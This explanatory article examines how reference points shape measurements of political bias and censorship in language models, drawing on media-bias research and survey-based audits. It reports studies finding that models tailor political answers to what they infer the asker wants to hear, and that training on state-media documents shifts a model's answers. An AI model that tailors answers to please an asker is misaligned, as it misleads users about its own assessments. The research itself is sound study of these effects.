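# Choosing a reference point when measuring political bias and information control in language models

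## What is a reference point, and why does a bias measurement need one?

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, answer political questions for hundreds of millions of people. Academic researchers and the models' developers test those answers for political bias and censorship. In such a test, called an audit, the auditor gives a model a set of prompts and scores its responses. The score is always a distance from a reference point, which is whatever the auditor treats as neutral or uncensored. A reference point can be a position on a scale, a text, another model or a written standard.

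Suppose an auditor places political positions on a scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right), and a model's answers average −1. The midpoint of the national legislature lies at +1, so against the legislature the model leans left by 2. The average member of the public stands at −1, and against the public the model is neutral. A panel of experts averages −3, and against the panel the same answers lean right by 2. In general form:

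score = measured position − reference position

The three scores are −1 − 1 = −2, −1 − (−1) = 0, and −1 − (−3) = +2. An auditor who reports the raw −1 as a left lean is also using a reference point, the zero of the scale, and whoever built the scale decided where zero lies.

*Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) uses 89 political statements from two questionnaires, which two of its authors labelled as left or right. A model's net agreement with each side is the share of that side's statements it agrees with minus the share it disagrees with. Its score is its net agreement with the right-wing statements minus its net agreement with the left-wing ones, divided by two. A model with a net agreement of 0.5 on left statements and −0.1 on right statements scores (−0.1 − 0.5) / 2 = −0.3, a left lean on a scale from −1 to 1. Zero therefore means equal net agreement with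 both sets. If the right-wing statements are harsher than the left-wing ones, a moderate who rejects the harsh ones scores left of zero.

Slant is an output's position relative to political camps, and measuring it requires only a scale. Bias is slant measured against a reference point that someone considers right. Calling an output biased therefore includes a claim about where it ought to lie, which the measurement cannot establish. Faulborn and colleagues criticize the field for lacking a clear definition of political bias. In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) uses "stance" instead of "bias", arguing that contested positions are matters of debate rather than distortions.

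The middle of the scale is not automatically the right reference point either. Fisher, Appel and colleagues, in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, point out that moderate views are a political position like any other, though they follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in holding that neutrality can be a matter of degree. On some topics, hardly anybody wants a model to take the middle position, such as one halfway between Nazism and its opponents. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, asked six AI systems about abortion, Catalan independence, climate change and Nazism, and treated the last two as settled, climate change by science and Nazism by morality.

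### The parts of an audit

An auditor chooses topics, words the prompts, decides how to elicit and score answers, and finally chooses a reference point. Each of the earlier steps can introduce an unstated reference point.

A reference point first enters a bias measurement through the choice of topic, which can bring with it an assumption about the right answer. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) asked 17 models about Taiwan's sovereignty in Chinese and in English. Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, counts answers that repeat the Chinese Communist Party's account among the most severe failings. An official in Beijing could ask the same questions and score the same answers the opposite way.

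Topics also matter when none of them is loaded. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave models a Swiss election questionnaire of 75 policy questions and then asked them to vote on 48 real Swiss referendums. On the questionnaire, the eight leading models in the comparison agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the Centre party. On the referendums, they agreed with the Centre party 22 points more than with the Social Democrats. Some of the shift probably comes from the answer format, since the questionnaire offered four options and the referendums only yes or no, but Barmettler's main finding is the change of direction, which does not depend on the exact size of either gap.

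Prompt wording can also shift the measured bias, and less visibly. Chalkidis wrote two sets of prompts about climate change, both meant to be neutral, and scored the answers of OpenAI's GPT 5.4 mini from −2 (climate action is urgent) to +2 (it is not). When the prompts requested information, answers to the first set scored −1.63 and answers to the second scored −0.39. The first set came from templates whose topic slot was filled with "the climate change and the appropriate policy response". Chalkidis attributes the gap to the model interpreting that phrase as a claim that the problem is severe. An auditor using only the first set would have reported a strong lean, much of it caused by the leading wording.

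A prompt may not be neutral even if it reveals nothing about the asker. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put 500 American survey questions to six models. With no introduction, the answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans on 70–77% of the questions. When the asker began with "As a conservative Republican", the share fell to 14–43%, but introducing the asker as a progressive Democrat raised it only to 85–93%. Part of that asymmetry arises because a share that starts high has little room to rise. But when asked what the unidentified asker wanted to hear, the models also picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time. Such self-reports are weak evidence of how a model works, but the shift in the answers is hard to dismiss. It means that an audit using a single prompt measures the model together with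 the audience that the prompt implies.

Elicitation is the choice between making the model pick an option and letting it write freely. A forced choice prevents a balanced answer. For example, a model that must agree or disagree with a statement on regulating companies cannot reply that both sides have a case. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave 84 unfinished sentences to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and its assistant version completed the political ones with even-handed summaries. Tam suggests that the left lean in earlier studies may be a product of forced choice. Forced choice cannot fully explain the lean, since Faulborn and colleagues let models answer mostly in free text and still found it in the assistant versions. But they asked models to respond to a statement, which invites a verdict more than an unfinished sentence does.

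A model's answering habits can also be mistaken for political bias. In Barmettler's referendums, xAI's Grok voted no 45 times out of 48, on progressive and conservative proposals alike. The same habit would have looked like conservatism if most of the proposals had been progressive. Some models instead agree with whatever the auditor puts to them. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) posed every proposition along with its reverse in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* to cancel out this habit. A score of zero can be just as misleading. One hypothesis in *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) is that the smallest models land near the centre of the Political Compass, a popular online quiz, because their answers barely depend on the content of the questions.

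A model judge, which is a second language model with a scoring guide, now often scores the answers when they are long free text. The guide may contain its own reference point. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), the judge receives a left-wing text and a right-wing text, and gives the middle mark to an answer that is balanced between them. If the left-wing text would sit at −4 on the scale from the opening example and the right-wing text at +8, a balanced answer would sit at +2.

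The judge's own leanings can affect the result too, so Chalkidis used three judges, from China, the European Union and the United States, and took the majority verdict. The judges agreed closely overall, but least on the war in Ukraine, with the Chinese judge furthest from the other two. A measurement also needs a rule for handling refusals. Chalkidis leaves them out of the average, while Timoneda counts them as a separate result and includes answers that discuss the question without taking a position. The two rules would give quite different results for a model that takes a position only when it matches one side's.

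The last kind of reference point is one that the auditor states explicitly. Barmettler uses the centre of the Swiss parliament, computed from the questionnaire answers of 184 elected members, and all 66 models in the questionnaire study lie to the left of it. The next election could move that centre even if the models stayed the same. Barmettler's second reference point is the electorate. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose the winning side in 47 of the 48 referendums, although its training text may have included some of the results. Researchers of news media had earlier used the centre of the US Congress as their zero point. Some developers compare the answers a model gives to paired prompts, which are identical except for the political side they concern.

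A written rule can also serve as a reference point. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), a comparison of xAI's online encyclopedia with Wikipedia, the judges used a definition of neutrality modelled on Wikipedia's own. The stated reasons are sensible: the definition is widely understood, and Grokipedia offers no alternative. But the standard still comes from one of the two encyclopedias being compared.

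### Where a model's political behaviour comes from

A model can acquire a political slant at any stage of its development. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text and picks up the slant of that text. Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found 3.1 million documents matching Chinese state-coordinated media in a large public training collection, 1.64% of its Chinese-language part. They then trained an open model further on such material. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of its answers to Chinese prompts were more favourable to the government than the original model's answers.

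Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. The developer trains it on examples of good answers, then on comparisons in which people or other models have rated one answer above another. Tam's experiment shows how much this can change the model's output, at least on the surface. Before post-training, Llama continued the words "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people". Afterwards, it gave a neutral description of the proposal.

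System instructions are text that the developer places before every conversation, and the developer can change them without retraining the model. In July 2025 xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported complaints that its answers had moved right. The evidence was users' impressions and one expert's explanation, not an audit. The pace of the edits is better documented. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) reproduces changes made to the instructions of the "Ask Grok" function within a single week, so an audit from the start of such a week may not describe the product at the end of it.

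Filters run outside the model, in the app or service. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, intercepted the traffic between five Chinese services and the user's browser. When asked "Who is the leader of China?", Alibaba's Qwen produced an ordinary answer naming Xi Jinping, and the service then replaced it on the screen with a content warning. An auditor who downloads the model and one who uses the website would record different results. Developers disclose only part of this process, and Timoneda concludes that an outsider usually cannot tell which step produced a given answer.

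### Hard and soft censorship

That uncertainty about causes is a reason to distinguish information control from censorship. Information control is any withholding, diluting or replacing of political information, whatever the cause. Censorship, in the strict sense, is information control that results from a government's requirement or pressure. The labels "hard" and "soft" describe the form of the answer, and auditors often apply them without knowing the cause. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* that they use "censorship" loosely, because intent is often impossible to establish from outside.

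Hard censorship is a refusal, an error message or a stock denial in place of an answer. Soft censorship is an answer that leaves out or plays down key facts, such as a life of Stalin that doesn't mention the accusations of genocide. Researchers can count refusals without a reference point, but they need one to call the refusals excessive. They need one even to count cases of soft censorship, because identifying an omission requires knowing what the answer should have contained. Noels and colleagues had no independent list of what belongs in a description of a politician, so they counted an omission when a model left out a point that at least 80% of the models had mentioned. Most of those models were Western, and the researchers concede that this may inflate the omission rates of non-Western models.

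An audit that counts only refusals can miss omissions, the soft form of information control. Noels and colleagues found that Baidu's Wenxiaoyan seldom refused to discuss Chinese political figures but often omitted things about them, though its answers were also shorter than average. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) measures only refusals, so it would find little information control in a model like this. The soft form also appears outside China. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that OpenAI's models have moved from open refusals towards summaries and redacted versions of what the user asked for. Under the strict definition, this is information control, and it counts as censorship only if there is evidence of government involvement.

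### Relative and absolute claims

A relative claim, such as "Model A refuses more often than model B", depends less on the reference point than an absolute claim, such as "Model A is censored". If we add a second model at +2 to the opening example, it lies 3 points to the right of the first whether the zero is the legislature, the public or the panel, because the reference position cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. But which model is more biased still depends on the reference point. Against the legislature at +1, the first model is off by 2 and the second by 1, while against the public, the first is off by 0 and the second by 3.

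Studies of censorship often use terms that sound absolute but are defined by comparison. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of DeepSeek's R1 model, uses "local censorship" to mean that R1 refuses a topic while a set of reference models, including OpenAI's o1, Gemini and Llama, does not. If all the models refuse, it calls this "global censorship". The definition also attributes local refusals to the policies or intentions of the model's owner, which comparing outputs cannot establish.

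Results from Chinese services show what a relative comparison can and cannot establish. Ablove and colleagues put 80 questions to each service in three written forms (English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese) and repeated every query five times. Baidu-Chat blocked 186 of the 240 queries at least once, while ByteDance's Doubao blocked 14. Both companies have the same regulator, so the law alone cannot explain the difference. The lower count does not show that Doubao is uncensored, because it covers only visible blocks, and an unblocked answer may still omit information. The researchers and three specialists in Chinese information controls also chose the questions to trigger the filters, so the result does not mean that Baidu-Chat blocks three-quarters of ordinary questions.

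## How did researchers of the news media define the political centre?

Long before anyone audited a language model, researchers had to choose a political centre to study whether the American news media lean left. *A Measure of Media Bias* (Groseclose and Milyo, 2005) set off much of the argument. It placed 20 news outlets on the same scale as members of the US Congress, with the average member as the centre, and 18 of the outlets fell to the left of that point. Critics disputed both the scale and the choice of centre, and two other research teams built measures that avoid some of these problems.

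### From citations to a score

Groseclose and Milyo counted how often members of Congress cited each of 200 think tanks and policy groups between 1993 and 2002. They then counted how often news outlets cited the same groups, leaving out editorials, letters and book reviews. They discarded citations that attacked a group or gave it a label such as "conservative", because they wanted only cases in which the speaker treated the group as a disinterested expert. Supporters of Al Gore coded about half of the data, and supporters of George W. Bush coded the rest.

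Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), a liberal lobbying group, rates members of Congress by their votes from 0 (most conservative) to 100 (most liberal). Groseclose and Milyo used a version of these ratings adjusted to be comparable across years and between the House and the Senate. The average Republican scored 16.1 and the average Democrat 84.3.

With these ratings, nobody had to judge whether a think tank was liberal. The members who cited the Heritage Foundation had an average rating of 20.0, those who cited the Brookings Institution 53.3, and those who cited the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities 88.3. A few results look odd, such as the American Civil Liberties Union's score of 49.8, which put it slightly right of centre because conservatives liked to quote its opposition to a campaign finance bill. Leaving that group out hardly changed the outlets' average score.

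Groseclose and Milyo then turned the counts into a model of choice. The probability that a member who cites some group will cite group j is

P(cite j) = exp(a_j + b_j x) / Σ_k exp(a_k + b_k x)

Here x is the member's adjusted ADA rating, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the groups. The number a_j stands for everything unrelated to ideology that makes group j worth citing, such as a reputation for good research. The number b_j describes how the group's appeal changes as the person citing it becomes more liberal.

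For example, Brookings has an estimated b of 0.038, and the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, has an estimated b of 0.026. The difference is 0.012, so each additional ADA point multiplies the ratio of Brookings citations to AEI citations by exp(0.012), an increase of about 1.2%. Over the 68 points between the average Republican and the average Democrat, the ratio grows about 2.3-fold.

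To score an outlet, Groseclose and Milyo replaced x with an unknown c and estimated the rating at which a member of Congress would cite groups in the same proportions as the outlet. Suppose Brookings and AEI were the only groups, and an outlet's ratio of Brookings to AEI citations was 1.5 times that of the average Republican. Then c would be 16.1 + ln(1.5)/0.012, or about 50. In the real calculation, they fitted 44 groups individually and pooled the rarely cited ones into six more.

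The model yields only relative positions. Adding the same constant to every b_j leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the estimates show that Brookings is to the left of AEI but not whether Brookings is left-wing. An outlet's score likewise shows only where it falls among members of Congress, so the centre has to be defined separately.

### Choosing the centre

Groseclose and Milyo wanted the centre to represent the American voter, so they estimated it from the average ratings of the House and the Senate in 1995–1999. They weighted senators by the population of their states, since small states are overrepresented and tend to vote conservative. They also added imaginary, very liberal members for Washington, D.C., which has no voting representation. This gave a centre of 50.1. As a check, they repeated the calculation for 1975–1994, when Congress was more liberal, and got 54.0.

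| News outlet | ADA score | Distance from 50.1 | Distance from 54.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal (news pages) | 85.1 | 35.0 left | 31.1 left |
| New York Times | 73.7 | 23.6 left | 19.7 left |
| CBS Evening News | 73.7 | 23.6 left | 19.7 left |
| Washington Post | 66.6 | 16.5 left | 12.6 left |
| NPR Morning Edition | 66.3 | 16.2 left | 12.3 left |
| USA Today | 63.4 | 13.3 left | 9.4 left |
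| NewsHour with Jim Lehrer | 55.8 | 5.7 left | 1.8 left |
| Fox News Special Report | 39.7 | 10.4 right | 14.3 right |
| Washington Times | 35.4 | 14.7 right | 18.6 right |

The average outlet scored 62.6. The same 18 outlets are left of centre whether the centre is 50.1 or 54.0, but the ranking of outlets by closeness to the centre changes. Fox News Special Report is the fifth most centrist outlet with the lower centre and the fifteenth with the higher one. An outlet scoring 52 would change from left-leaning to right-leaning if the centre moved from 50.1 to 54.0.

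Groseclose and Milyo acknowledge that nearly all of these outlets might count as right of centre by world standards. They prefer an American centre because the outlets' customers are American and so is the debate about them. They also offer some evidence from outside the model. Three of the four moderators in the 2004 presidential and vice-presidential debates came from the three outlets nearest to their centre, and both campaigns had accepted them. This is a sensible check, though campaigns may accept a moderator for reasons unrelated to a programme's slant.

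Researchers who use Congress to define the centre still assume that it reflects voters' views. Gelman, in *Thoughts on Groseclose book on media bias*, treats moving from relative to absolute positions as a separate step that needs its own defence. Writing for VoxEU, the economist Riccardo Puglisi and the political scientist James Snyder report Gelman's further point that if conservative interest groups influence elections or votes in Congress, Congress is to the right of the public. The corrections for small states and Washington would not remove that error.

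### Distance from opinion or distortion of the news

Groseclose and Milyo call their result a "strong liberal bias", but by bias they mean something like a taste, not dishonesty or inaccuracy. In two of their examples, the New York Times reported that the tax authority was auditing the working poor more often and high earners less often, and the Washington Times reported that Congress had set aside $304,000 to restore opera houses. Both reports were true, but a liberal would be more likely to mention the first and a conservative the second. They suggest that readers who want to keep "bias" for inaccuracy can use "slant" instead.

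Groseclose later extended this work in a popular book, *Left Turn*. In *Remarks on Groseclose's Left Turn*, Gross, Shalizi and Gelman (2011) argue that the measure shows how far the media are from the audience's opinions, not how far they distort the news. They draw a comparison with hiring, where a staff that does not mirror the population is not enough to prove that a firm discriminates. Groseclose and Milyo had conceded most of this in 2005, so the objection applies mainly to the book, where Groseclose claims in the subtitle that liberal media bias "distorts the American mind".

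An example in the original paper shows how much the two meanings can differ. Suppose most of the facts about free trade favour it, but liberals and moderates in Congress believe it is harmful and mostly cite facts against it. Under Groseclose and Milyo's definition, an unbiased journalist must also report more facts against free trade. They accept this consequence, and suggest that journalists should perhaps give priority to a fair selection of the facts. They defend their definition on the grounds that nobody can measure such a selection.

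### Do reporters and politicians cite for the same reasons?

The most damaging objection is that Groseclose and Milyo used the same a_j for members of Congress and news outlets, which assumes that both have the same reasons, apart from ideology, for citing a group. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan disputed this assumption in a 2005 blog post, *The problems with the Groseclose/Milyo study of media bias*, and again in *Does the US Media Have a Liberal Bias?* (2012). He argues that reporters look for experts, while politicians look for support. If the groups with the most recognized experts are mostly on the left, a reporter who chooses sources only for their expertise will appear liberal.

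In the two-group example, if reporters cited Brookings 1.5 times as often relative to AEI only because they found its staff more useful, the formula would turn that preference into 34 points of liberalism. With 50 groups, the error would depend on how closely expertise and ideology are correlated across all of them, and it could be much smaller or even be in the opposite direction.

Nyhan gives other reasons why citations in the press and in Congress might differ. The Heritage Foundation puts much of its effort into reaching legislators, so Congress may cite it more than the press does even if the press is balanced. A story about racism may quote the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People without quoting an opponent, because few reporters would think the story needs one. The method also counts only the listed groups. If an article quotes a Bush administration official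 and then Amnesty International in reply, only Amnesty is counted, so a balanced article moves the outlet's score to the left.

Groseclose and Milyo had anticipated the argument about expertise. They reply that a preference for expertise would make the media look too liberal only if two statements are both true or both false, namely that reporters care more about quality than politicians do and that the liberal groups are the better ones. If just one is true, the media would look too conservative. They also tested the argument with three rough signs that a group is scholarly: it does not invite the public to join, it has staff with titles such as "fellow", and it is not based on K Street, the Washington street known for lobbying firms. Allowing reporters to favour such groups changed the average outlet's score by no more than three points.

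Nyhan objects that the signs used in this test are unreliable. He argues that conservative groups had deliberately copied the outward features of research institutes, so the first two signs put the Family Research Council, a Christian advocacy group, in the same class as the RAND Corporation. The test therefore does little to rule out his explanation, though it does not confirm it either, and the direction of the error remains unknown.

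### Scores that change with the years

An outlet's score also depends on the period of coverage counted. Groseclose and Milyo chose a period for each outlet long enough to yield about 300 citations, which was more than 13 years for CBS Evening News and four months of 2002 for the Wall Street Journal. The Journal's publisher complained that how newsworthy particular groups were could vary widely over such different periods.

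Gasper (2011), in *Shifting Ideologies?*, reanalysed the same data in overlapping four-year periods and found that the estimates were unstable, with all the outlets he analysed looking more moderate or more conservative in the later periods. He concludes, in a passage quoted in Good Authority's *More on the Groseclose-Milyo Measure of Media Bias* (2011), that the data show liberal outlets in the early 1990s but conservative ones by the start of the next decade.

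Gasper also found that leaving out one group, the National Taxpayers Union, lowered the outlets' scores by nearly nine points on average. Members of Congress cited this right-leaning group 566 times, more than any other, while the media cited it only 63 times, which helps explain why including it makes the media look liberal. Subtracting nine points from the published average of 62.6 would leave the average outlet at about 54, where Groseclose and Milyo put their alternative centre.

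The ordering of the outlets is more credible than the conclusion about the press as a whole. Few people would be surprised that the Washington Times is to the right of the New York Times, and the order does not depend on where the centre lies. The claim that nearly all the media lean left rests on choosing the right centre, list of groups and years.

### Partisan phrases

In *What Drives Media Slant?*, the economists Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) developed a measure that does not use a neutral point. They compared the language of 433 daily newspapers with speeches in Congress in 2005. Their standard example is the federal tax on the property of people who have died. Republicans called it the "death tax" 365 times and the "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats called it the "death tax" 35 times and the "estate tax" 195 times. The Washington Post used "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death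 tax", while the more conservative Washington Times used it only 1.3 times as often.

Gentzkow and Shapiro did not pick such phrases by hand. A statistical test selected the 1,000 phrases that best separated the two parties, after they had removed procedural phrases and very common ones. For each phrase p they fitted a line relating its share of a member's partisan phrases to the vote for George W. Bush in the member's district or state. The line has an intercept α_p and a slope β_p, and the slope is positive for Republican phrases. With f_p as the phrase's share in a newspaper, the newspaper's score is

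slant = Σ_p β_p (f_p − α_p) / Σ_p β_p²

Gentzkow and Shapiro's index estimates how Republican a district would be if its representative talked like a given newspaper. The average newspaper scored 0.473, which corresponds to a district where Bush won about 47% of the two-party vote. They state that the index can be used to compare newspapers with each other, but not with "true" or "unbiased" reporting.

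The index is noisy. When Gentzkow and Shapiro applied it to members of Congress, whose districts are known, its correlation with the true values was 0.61. They square this to get 0.37 and infer that about 63% of the variation among newspapers may be noise. The index can also register a newspaper's subject matter as slant. They had to drop the Chicago Defender, a Black newspaper, because its score was more than 13 standard deviations from the average. This was in large part due to the phrase "African American", which strongly predicts a liberal speaker in Congress.

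Gentzkow and Shapiro used as a reference point the slant that would earn each newspaper the most money given the politics of its potential readers. For the average paper this was 0.460, very close to the actual 0.473. A paper can match its market and still mislead its readers, so this comparison does not measure accuracy. The result was different for cable television, where Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) estimated that Fox News would have attracted the most viewers with a much more centrist slant than it had.

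Groseclose later cited the phrase index in defence of his own scores. Only six outlets appear in both studies, and Nyhan shows that the comparison is weak evidence because the correlation between the two sets of scores depends heavily on which outlets are included. It is 0.36 for all six and 0.94 without the Wall Street Journal, which Groseclose had grounds to think the phrase index had misplaced. If the Washington Times is left out instead, it is −0.90. Nyhan still considers the phrase method the better starting point for research.

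### Ballot propositions

*The Balanced US Press* (Puglisi and Snyder, 2015) compares newspapers with voters directly. In many American states, citizens vote on proposed laws, and newspapers recommend a yes or a no beforehand. Because newspapers and voters answer the same question, the comparison does not need Congress as a stand-in for the public.

The method relies on cases where a newspaper and the voters disagree about a ballot proposition. If voters clearly choose the liberal side and the newspaper recommends the conservative one, the newspaper must be to the right of the median voter, the person with half the electorate on either side. If the newspaper also recommends the liberal side, it could be on either side of that voter, so Puglisi and Snyder exclude the case. Their main score is the number of disagreements in which the newspaper took the conservative side minus the number in which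 it took the liberal side, divided by the total number of disagreements. A newspaper that took the conservative side in 60 disagreements and the liberal side in 40 scores (60 − 40)/100 = 0.2. Puglisi and Snyder mostly used the recommendations of interest groups, such as labour unions and business associations, to decide which side of a proposition was conservative.

The average for newspapers across all states was 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, with a standard error of 0.07. By this measure, the American press as a whole leans neither way, although individual papers lean one way or the other.

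That average combines large gaps in opposite directions on particular issues. On gay rights, voters took the conservative side in 68% of the propositions, but newspapers recommended it only 3% of the time, for a score of −0.99. On the minimum wage, voters took the conservative side in 14% of cases and newspapers recommended it in almost 78%, for a score of 1.00. If the two issues produced equal numbers of disagreements, the press would look balanced. If gay rights produced three times as many as the minimum wage, the score would be about −0.5. The centre depends on which questions reach the ballot, just as the Swiss results in Barmettler's audit depended on whether models answered a questionnaire or voted on referendums.

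The two studies differ in the material they examined as well as in their reference points. Groseclose and Milyo studied the news content of 20 mostly national outlets, while Puglisi and Snyder studied recommendations on the editorial pages of a much larger set of newspapers and compared each newspaper with voters in its own state. Puglisi and Snyder also compared news pages with editorial pages, using the partisan phrases and a count of stories about political scandals. They found that news pages were on average very close to editorial pages, if anything slightly to the right. This suggests that the news is balanced too, but the evidence is weaker than for editorials because neither measure has a neutral point and each correlates only moderately with the ballot score. In both studies, however, news outlets were mostly more moderate than the political parties.

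### The unobserved population of events

Neither measure can show whether a newspaper gives events the coverage they deserve. Suppose a paper prints twice as many stories about Republican scandals as about Democratic ones. The paper could be biased, or there could have been twice as many Republican scandals. The political scientist Tim Groeling calls this the problem of the "unobserved population", because researchers can see what journalists published but usually not the stories they could have published but didn't.

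Puglisi and Snyder scored newspapers on their coverage of 13 scandals involving Democrats and 19 involving Republicans. They subtracted the number of stories about Republican scandals from the number about Democratic ones and divided by the total number of stories, so a positive score favours Republicans. A newspaper that ran the same number of stories on every scandal would score (13 − 19)/(13 + 19) = −0.19 and would appear to lean towards the Democrats. That score would be a fair neutral point only if the scandals were equally serious. Puglisi and Snyder warn that zero is not neutral on this measure, and that it is unclear how to define a neutral position at all.

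Researchers can avoid the problem where a record of the events exists. Scientific American's *Going beyond Fair and Balanced* describes how Groeling compared the presidential approval polls that television networks had commissioned with the ones they broadcast. The economists John Lott and Kevin Hassett similarly compared newspaper headlines about the economy with the official figures behind them. Groseclose and Milyo praise Lott and Hassett's design because it does not equate fairness with equal numbers of good and bad headlines, which would be misleading if the economy were doing very well.

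Such records are rare. Groseclose and Milyo see no way for a researcher to determine what proportion of all possible news stories should deal with corporate fraud, or with the children of parents who both work. They used Congress partly to avoid this question. A talk abstract from Caltech's *Ulric B. and Evelyn L. Bray Social Sciences Seminar* distinguishes two kinds of partisan bias, in which events outlets cover and in how they present them. Measuring either kind requires comparing outlets that covered the same events.

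### From newspapers to other texts

An auditor of language models can easily meet that condition by asking every model the same question. The auditor then chooses the topics, so two answers cannot differ because one model had more scandals to write about. But the answers can still differ in which facts they include, and an auditor may have no independent record to judge them against. Noels and colleagues had no such record of what a description of a politician should include.

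Nyhan's objection also applies whenever a researcher calibrates a scale on one kind of text and uses it on another, as some auditors do when they compare model output with the language of Congress. An assistant may write "estate tax" because that is the tax's legal name, or cite a think tank because its report appears in a search result. Before treating such choices as evidence of political slant, an auditor would have to show that they vary with slant in the assistant's own answers, for instance by scoring texts whose slant is already known from another source.

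## Can public opinion supply the neutral point for a language model?

An auditor who measures a model's distance from public opinion does not have to decide which political views are right. Groseclose and Milyo wanted their centre to represent American voters, and many auditors of language models want the same. They have estimated this centre from questionnaires, surveys, the words and positions of politicians, and the judgement of ordinary readers. Nearly all of these comparisons place the leading models left of centre on American questions, though by very different distances. In Sweden, most of the models in a large 2026 study came out near the middle.

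### The zero of a questionnaire

The Political Compass presents 62 propositions with four possible answers each, from strong disagreement to strong agreement. It converts the answers into scores from −10 to +10 on an economic axis and a social axis. Its makers do not publish the weights it uses. *Navigating the digital spectrum* recovered them by submitting 372 sets of random answers to the website and fitting a linear formula to the scores. Eighteen propositions affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score, and one, about monopolies, affects neither.

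Whoever chose those weights also determined where zero falls. Random answers score zero on average, but that point is not tied to the average opinion of any population, and the propositions have hardly changed since 2001. A single set of random answers would typically score about 2 points from zero on the economic axis and 1.2 points on the social one, so an auditor who runs the test once and gets −1.5 on the economic axis cannot rule out that the model answered at random. Pew Research Center's typology quiz, which Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* used alongside the Compass, avoids part of the problem with the zero point because it compares each result with the broader population.

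Faulborn and colleagues tried to improve on the Compass by adding items from the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey with documented and tested questions. They used three versions of each of their 89 statements: the original, a paraphrase and a political opposite. The opposites, like Guey and colleagues' reversed propositions, are meant to cancel out a model's tendency to agree. They also varied the lead-in, because *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) had found that it alters a model's answers to the Compass. With ten lead-ins, 11 models and three runs of each combination, they collected 88,110 answers.

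The two questionnaires ranked the models similarly, with rank correlations of 0.6 on cultural issues and 0.71 on economic ones. The Compass exaggerated the left lean of some models, notably OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Wording could also change the political direction of an answer. GPT-3.5 agreed with the Compass statement that people who refuse to work should not expect society's support, but it also agreed with the World Values Survey statement that government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone, so an auditor who asked only one of these questions about public assistance would have misjudged the model.

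No model landed clearly on the right on either questionnaire, and the assistant versions scored further left than the text predictors they were built from. For the text predictors, the wording of the prompt could determine the result. One small Llama 2 model scored moderately left when asked for its opinion and far to the right when the prompt used the words "please respond". All 11 models are now several generations old, so the study is more useful as evidence about questionnaires than about current products.

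Faulborn and colleagues improved the questions but not the reference point. They did not compare the models with the people who answered the World Values Survey, so their neutral point still depends on which statements they chose, not on what any population thinks.

Tam argued in June 2026 that the answer options cause a further problem. Suppose a model presents both sides of every issue when it can write freely, but gives the left-wing side slightly more space. If it can only agree or disagree, it might choose the left-wing answer every time and get the same score as a committed partisan. According to Tam, a forced-choice test cannot distinguish a model that favours liberal policies from one whose default answers happen to match them on the questions asked.

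Faulborn and colleagues' results support part of this argument. The one lead-in that required a rating from 1 to 5 shifted scores far more than the free-text lead-ins. But the shifts followed no pattern, and if Tam's explanation were right, they would have gone mostly to the left. Forced choice probably exaggerates the lean in some models without being its only source.

### Survey averages

An auditor can use real people's answers as the reference point instead of the questionnaire's zero. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) introduced OpinionQA, the data set that made this approach common. It contains the questions from 15 Pew polls of Americans, typically about 100 per poll, and the answers of thousands of respondents. It gives the distribution of answers to each question for the whole public and for each of 60 demographic groups. The auditor asks a model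 the same multiple-choice questions and measures how far its distribution of answers is from a group's.

The usual measure for ordered answer options is the Wasserstein distance, which is the amount of probability that has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. With k equally spaced options, it is

distance = Σ_j |F_model(j) − F_group(j)| / (k − 1)

Here F(j) is the share of answers at option j or earlier, and the sum covers every option except the last. Suppose a question offers "agree", "neither" and "disagree". Democrats' answers split 60%, 20% and 20%, Republicans' split 20%, 20% and 60%, and the model's split 50%, 30% and 20%. The model's distance from Democrats is (0.1 + 0)/2 = 0.05, and its distance from Republicans is (0.3 + 0.4)/2 = 0.35.

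This method has two advantages over the Compass. Nobody has to label an answer as left-wing, because the respondents' own party preferences show which side favors it, and the sample can represent the population. According to Törnberg and Schimmel, Santurkar and colleagues found that leading models matched educated, liberal Americans more closely than the general public. Törnberg and Schimmel repeated the comparison with newer models and 1,540 questions. Each of the six models was closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 57–63% of the questions, and on 75–82% of the 293 questions that divided the parties most. The same models also leaned left on the Compass and on Pew's typology questions, so the direction of the result does not depend on one questionnaire.

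However, matching the public is not the same as being neutral. If half the public agrees with a proposal and half disagrees, a model that always answers "neither" and a model that always agrees are both 0.5 away from the public by the formula above. Only a model that agreed half the time and disagreed half the time would match the public exactly, and few users would want an assistant whose opinion changed from one conversation to the next.

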